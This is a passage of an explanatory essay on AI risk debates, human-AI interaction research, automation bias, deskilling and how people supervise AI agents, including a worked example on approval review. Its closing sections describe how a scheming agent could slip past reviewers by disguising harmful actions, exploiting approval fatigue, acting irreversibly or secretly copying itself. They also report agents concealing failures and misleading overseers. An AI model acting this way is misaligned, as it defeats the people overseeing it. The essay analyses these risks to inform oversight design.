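If takeover stories crowded out concern, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they corrected for this, and the fall of 0.42 then narrowly missed significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The only significant result in the table is the rise of 0.18, which suggests that takeover stories can make people slightly more worried about present harms.

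In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of both about equally.

These are good experiments, but reading a few headlines once is very different from following the news for years. The reported effects also come from comparing people who read about existential threats with people who read nothing. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, readers lose what they would have learned from the second story. Comparing the group that read about existential threats with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to measuring that loss.

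Public concern also doesn't necessarily determine policy, since a minister may know that voters worry about fraud and still spend the budget on testing advanced models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

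Campaigners against extreme risks may have the harder task. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They say concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. Their work predates the furore of September 2026, when extinction attracted enormous attention, though it is unclear whether that attention will last.

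### Evidence on laws and budgets

O'Sullivan thinks governments have already shifted their attention away from present harms. He points out that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strictest duties for the largest models. Britain created a taskforce on extreme risks, which is now part of the AI Security Institute, and even the EU's AI Act, which does regulate present harms, has a section on systemic risks. Bareis and colleagues also cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, which dealt with AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

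Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument by asking, for each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content. Biden's order also addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs. They cite earlier research which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations were still receiving funding. They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported.

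One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he isn't a neutral judge. Their evidence also stops in 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on discrimination and on large models. Later that year Newsom signed one law on safety at the biggest AI developers and another on companion chatbots. These cases suggest that measures on present and future harms can advance or fail together, but a few examples can't show how lawmakers would have spent their time without talk of takeover.

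Any proper measurement would have to distinguish a falling share from a falling amount. Suppose a regulator spends £10 million on present harms and then receives another £20 million for advanced AI. The share for present harms drops from 100% to a third, but the money for work such as investigating fraud is unchanged. The new programme would have crowded out the old one only if it reduced the £10 million or kept it from growing.

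The same question arises about donations. Marcus guesses that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars. Many of their donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which also supports work on global health and animal welfare. If these donors weren't concerned about AI risk, they might have paid for malaria nets rather than research on biased software.

O'Sullivan says young researchers choose to study superintelligence because that is where the money and prestige are, and a person who spends five years on it can't spend those years studying surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data could be a priority for reducing present harm but do little to prevent a takeover.

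Events in the summer of 2026 have made it harder to separate speculative dangers from present ones. The intrusions that the AI Security Institute and Anthropic reported affected real people and organisations, and involved the behaviour that people who fear a takeover had warned about. O'Sullivan, however, describes the institute as concerned with extreme, hypothetical risks.

### Joining the two agendas

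Researchers who study present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and those who study loss of control usually call theirs AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) identifies four ways the two groups can deal with their differences. They can attack each other, ignore each other, work separately side by side, or look for shared problems. It recommends the last as a basis for collaboration. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies the division with network analysis and proposes joint research programmes and venues.

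*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety research should include any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Much of this research already applies to both present and future systems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help explain why a model rejects qualified job applicants, and could also help reveal a hidden goal.

Present harms can also contribute to existential risk without a superintelligence, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued before ChatGPT was released. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) gives an example reported by CNN. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft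 had taken off, when officials discovered the mistake. Checking an AI's claims before acting on them would prevent this kind of error and also make it harder for a scheming system to provoke a war.

Law could take a similar approach. One paper reviewed by Bareis and colleagues proposes basing AI regulation on rights such as life, personal security and property. Such a rule would apply to any system that endangered those rights, from a robot cleaner to a superintelligence, so lawmakers wouldn't have to agree on what counts as AGI.

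Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence. Their reasons are very different, but both proposals would stop companies from building what they say they are trying to build. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that private companies shouldn't have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Both camps could accept that argument.

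People worried about takeover and people worried about present harms often want different things. O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices direct workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. A ban on superintelligence would leave those devices in place, and a law against them wouldn't stop an AI from copying itself to another company's computers. The two bills could also compete for a legislature's time.

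## Why do some researchers want to work on human-AI interaction instead?

These researchers think people will keep or lose control of AI mainly through ordinary choices about how companies design it and how people use it. Companies are already deciding, for example, whether an agent asks before it deletes a file, whether its user can see what it is about to do, and whether a stop button works halfway through a task. Researchers can test these choices on real people, whereas nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that talk of takeover is a distraction.

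Most of these researchers come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) argue that AI developers are repeating a mistake from the 1980s, with more serious consequences. Engineers at that time designed personal computers around the technology and neglected ordinary users, and the field developed to correct this. Xu and colleagues grouped about 890 papers under seven problems that older software didn't have, such as behaviour that designers can't fully predict. They also cite warnings that AI could eventually replace people, and treat these as a reason to start this work early.

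Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doesn't share that fear. In a 2021 essay he rejected the idea that autonomous machines can exceed "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". He has opposed machine autonomy since at least 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents that would act on their own initiative, based on what they knew of their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and direct. He blames stock-market flash crashes, fatal self-driving car accidents and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on the preference for autonomy.

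### Automation and control as separate scales

For decades, engineers ranked automation on a single scale, on which more automation always meant less human control. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version in 1978. At the lowest of its ten levels, the computer offers no help. At level five it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

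Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, uses two scales instead. One measures how much the machine does by itself, and the other how much control people have. This gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano: the player does the work, and mastering it is part of the pleasure | Digital camera: it adjusts the settings, but the photographer chooses the picture |
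| **Low human control** | Clock: it does one simple job by itself | Airbag: it inflates before anyone could decide |

Human-centred AI, in Shneiderman's sense, usually aims for tools like the camera, whose automation extends what people can do while leaving them in charge. He makes exceptions for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act at once. People must exercise their control over these beforehand, through careful design and testing, and afterwards, by monitoring how they perform.

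Both automation and human control can go too far. The 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system couldn't fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill, for example when a train driver takes a bend too fast. Automatic speed limits prevent this by taking some control away from the driver. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these dangers over-automation and over-control.

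The framework shows that automation doesn't have to reduce control, but not that control stays equally easy as automation increases. A camera takes a picture only when someone presses the button, and it shows the result immediately. An agent might take hundreds of steps in an hour, and its user would need far more time and attention to control each one as closely.

### Tools or teammates?

Shneiderman also objects to treating AI as a colleague. In his 2020 paper he says that computers "are not teammates", and in the 2021 essay he predicts that the most successful systems will be "supertools". A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts but doesn't decide where to cut. His main reason is that people have to answer for what happens, so they must be able to predict what the machine will do. He also wants every robot to carry a flight recorder like an aircraft's, so that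 investigators can learn from failures and near misses.

Wei Xu, a psychologist who helped write the 2021 review, has his own programme for human-centred AI. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) calls on developers to consider human factors, technology and ethics together, and lists eight guiding principles, including transparency, human control and sustainability. Unlike Shneiderman, he accepts AI as a potential collaborator, as long as people lead and make the final decisions. Such a system might monitor its user's state and act without waiting for a command. Xu acknowledges Shneiderman's concern that the idea of teamwork could lead developers to build systems that people can't control.

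Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people should be more involved in the final decision when the risk is higher. They would let AI handle data entry alone, require supervision when it moderates online content, and allow it only to assist with surgery or weapons. This is a sensible starting point for decisions that can wait. Applied literally, though, it would require a driver to approve inflating an airbag, which is why Shneiderman makes an exception for devices that must act at once.

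Others object to the name "human-centred AI". In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that AI is always human-centred, because it always takes over some human mental work and often relies on hidden workers. By this definition, even an abacus is AI. Guest prefers to ask what a technology does to people's abilities. A calculator is harmless to adults who can already add, but it can stop a child from learning how. The definition is too broad to help regulate chatbots, but the question is good, because a company could call a product human-centred while its users were losing their skills.

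The field has also done less testing than its argument suggests. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on how people actively interact with AI. It found that many studies left out the people who would use the system. It also found that recent work mostly examined low-risk uses such as education, leisure and sports, and neglected healthcare and security, where losing control would matter more.

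### How people perform with AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on. When the machine fails, the operator has to deal with the hardest problems but is no longer ready for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening with AI agents, and that supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

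People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible, but not how often they would be misled at work, because real products make far fewer mistakes and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

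An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the typical reader spotted 71% of a set of cancers unaided but only 39% when using an AI that had missed them. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In another study, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through medical cases, and those given some deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who weren't. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

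AI can still make people much better at some tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. But when 50 doctors worked on complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the results differ because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

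*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison of people working with AI against people or AI working alone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

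The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

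Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, adding a human supervisor will more often reduce accuracy as AI improves. But in more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, which might work better. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of protection against disaster, because a supervisor who makes a system slightly less accurate might still be worth having if they prevent one catastrophe.

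One of their findings raises a doubt about Xu's first principle, transparency. On average, neither having the AI explain its advice nor having it state its confidence made a significant difference. Explanations may still help if they make an answer easier to check, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make people trust that answer more.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence that using AI weakens people's skills comes from Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had begun using it to find growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. Sánchez reports that in the three months before AI became routine, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations, compared with 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so differences in the patients or the season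 might explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
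|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The trial can't rule out a small loss of skill, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period. It also measured polyps, not adenomas. Still, it is a good reason not to assume the Polish result applies everywhere.

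The danger may be greater for people who are still learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of heavier AI use tended to improve more slowly, but those linked to elite competition teams did not. The elite programmers may have used AI to supplement their practice, while others used it to avoid practising. Neither study shows that AI use caused the difference, since people who rely on it may differ in other ways.

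Even if AI were eroding skills widely, companies might not notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show how people perform with it, but not what they could later do without it. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### Supervising agents

Agents are harder to supervise because they act as well as advise. Almost 30 years after debating Shneiderman, Maes helped write one of the most detailed studies of how well people supervise agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that passing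 the check didn't prove the code was right.

Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Those who succeeded spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task and those who didn't spent 5.8, though the successful participants may have spent some of the extra time on repairs. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that subject knowledge helps more than familiarity with the tool.

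A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came straight after a task where the check had failed, participants caught it half the time. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in only one of 11 attempts. Those attempts came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have helped more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, their success rate with hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could also explain this.

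Outside the laboratory, many people don't review their agents' actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, an agent might ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

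Mitchell and colleagues call the loss of attention after repeated requests "approval fatigue". They also warn that if a company trains a later model on its users' approvals, careless approvals could teach that model that poor work is acceptable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review their actions, and notes that this can begin long before anything visibly fails.

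Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and concludes that the second can lead to a worse outcome because the reviewer gets tired. This result comes from a model of human attention, not a study of real reviewers, but it is consistent with reports of people turning off approval requests.

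*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how developers have begun to move away from simple yes-or-no requests for approval. People can instead review a plan before an agent starts, change an action it proposes, or redirect it mid-task, and the agent can flag irreversible actions. Microsoft argues that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person.

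### An invented example

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and two of them are harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions lets one through every five days. If time pressure reduces that to 50%, the reviewer lets one through every day. The reviewer has little incentive to be careful, since someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time.

Careful review takes two and a half minutes per action, or more than eight hours a day for all 200. Hurried review takes 30 seconds per action, or 100 minutes a day. The company is willing to pay for 100 minutes, so it looks for better ways to use that time.

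Previews show what an action would do. The reviewer reads that the agent will delete 4,000 files, 12 of them outside its project, instead of reading a line of code. Suppose previews raise the success rate of hurried review from 50% to 75%.

Batching groups routine actions so that the reviewer can approve them together. If 160 actions are routine, the reviewer has time to examine the other 40 carefully and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them. But suppose one in ten harmful actions is mistakenly put in a batch, where nobody catches it. If the agent proposes 200 harmful actions over 100 days, 20 get through in the batches and another 18 get past the careful review.

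| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful actions that get through in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 500 minutes | 20 |
| Hurried review of everything | 100 minutes | 100 |
| Hurried review with previews | 100 minutes | 50 |
| Careful review of 40 actions, the rest in batches | About 100 minutes | 38 |

Batching works only if the sorting is good. If half of the harmful actions ended up in the batches, 110 would get through, more than if reviewers hurried through every action.

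**Undo** reduces the damage from harmful actions that get through, but not their number. If people notice and reverse 80% of the 38, only about eight do lasting harm. The company can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't take back a password the agent has sent to a stranger.

**A stop control** limits ongoing harm. Suppose one of the remaining actions starts sending out 100 customer records a minute, and someone notices after ten minutes. If the stop control works immediately, 1,000 records get out, compared with 7,000 if the agent first spends another hour finishing its current task.

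The company could also test its reviewer by occasionally adding a harmless fake request that looks dangerous. It would then know how often the reviewer catches such requests, which might not match the reviewer's confidence.

### Would this work help against a superintelligence?

Research on human-AI interaction could help people keep the skills, habits and equipment they would need to resist a superintelligence. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep them practised in the work they supervise. An organisation that already limits its agents' access and regularly practises stopping them would also be better prepared for a more capable system than one that had let its agents act without approval for years. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains much of its influence because officials stop seeking independent advice, and better habits might prevent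 that.

The main argument against relying on this work is that most interfaces are designed for a system that reports truthfully and accepts correction. In the invented example, the agent wasn't trying to get its harmful actions approved. An agent that was trying could learn which actions go into the batches and disguise all its harmful actions to match. Over 100 days, all 200 would then get through instead of 38. It could choose actions that nobody can undo, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone used the stop control. It could also wear the reviewer down with harmless requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind has already anticipated attacks that exploit approval fatigue or hide behind innocent-looking summaries.

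Present systems don't fully meet the assumption either. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that concealed failures or gave misleading accounts of their reasoning, and in the 2026 tests, Mythos 5 often continued an attack after reading that its target was a real person. Designers can rely less on an agent's honesty by using separate software to identify which files an action would delete, and a stop control that cuts the agent's network connection without its cooperation. These measures would work until the system found a way around them, which a superintelligence might do quickly.

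Even if an AI were honest, people might not understand its reports well enough to judge them. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that when AI is better than its supervisors, their interventions tend to make outcomes worse, so the pressure to remove supervisors would be greatest with the most capable systems.

Better design would therefore help more with some routes to power than with others:

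| Route | How design could help | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| An agent recklessly exceeds its task | Narrow permissions, previews and a working stop control | People may switch these off to save time |
| People come to depend on AI | Regular practice without it, and decisions that people can reverse | Competitors may gain by dropping these precautions |
| AI manipulates officials | Clear sources and independent advice | Officials may be unable to judge advice from a more capable system |
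| AI gains control of weapons | A person with enough time and information to refuse | Some defensive weapons must act within seconds |
| AI secretly copies itself | Access limits and logs that expose an early attempt | A stop control can't reach a copy that nobody knows about |

Work on human-AI interaction would help most with the first two routes, which are also closest to present experience. The second route includes gradual disempowerment, but the main cause of that is competition, which a better interface can't remove.

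Shneiderman didn't design his framework for machines that surpass people, because he denied that machines could do so in any meaningful sense. A model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so he was probably too confident about the limits of machine intelligence and creativity. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on what machines can do, because people can still insist that a person or company answer for a system's actions, however clever the system is.

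The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that superintelligence is possible but disagrees with those who hope to supervise it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people could not meaningfully control such a system because they could neither understand nor predict it. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power available to AI and hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

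Aguirre's Tool AI is much like Shneiderman's supertools, though the two men disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. Aguirre's proposal would also create more work for interaction researchers. He says people's control over each tool must match its capability, and someone would have to measure whether it does. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues is a small example of such a test. Its participants missed most of the hidden faults, even though the agent wasn't trying to deceive them.
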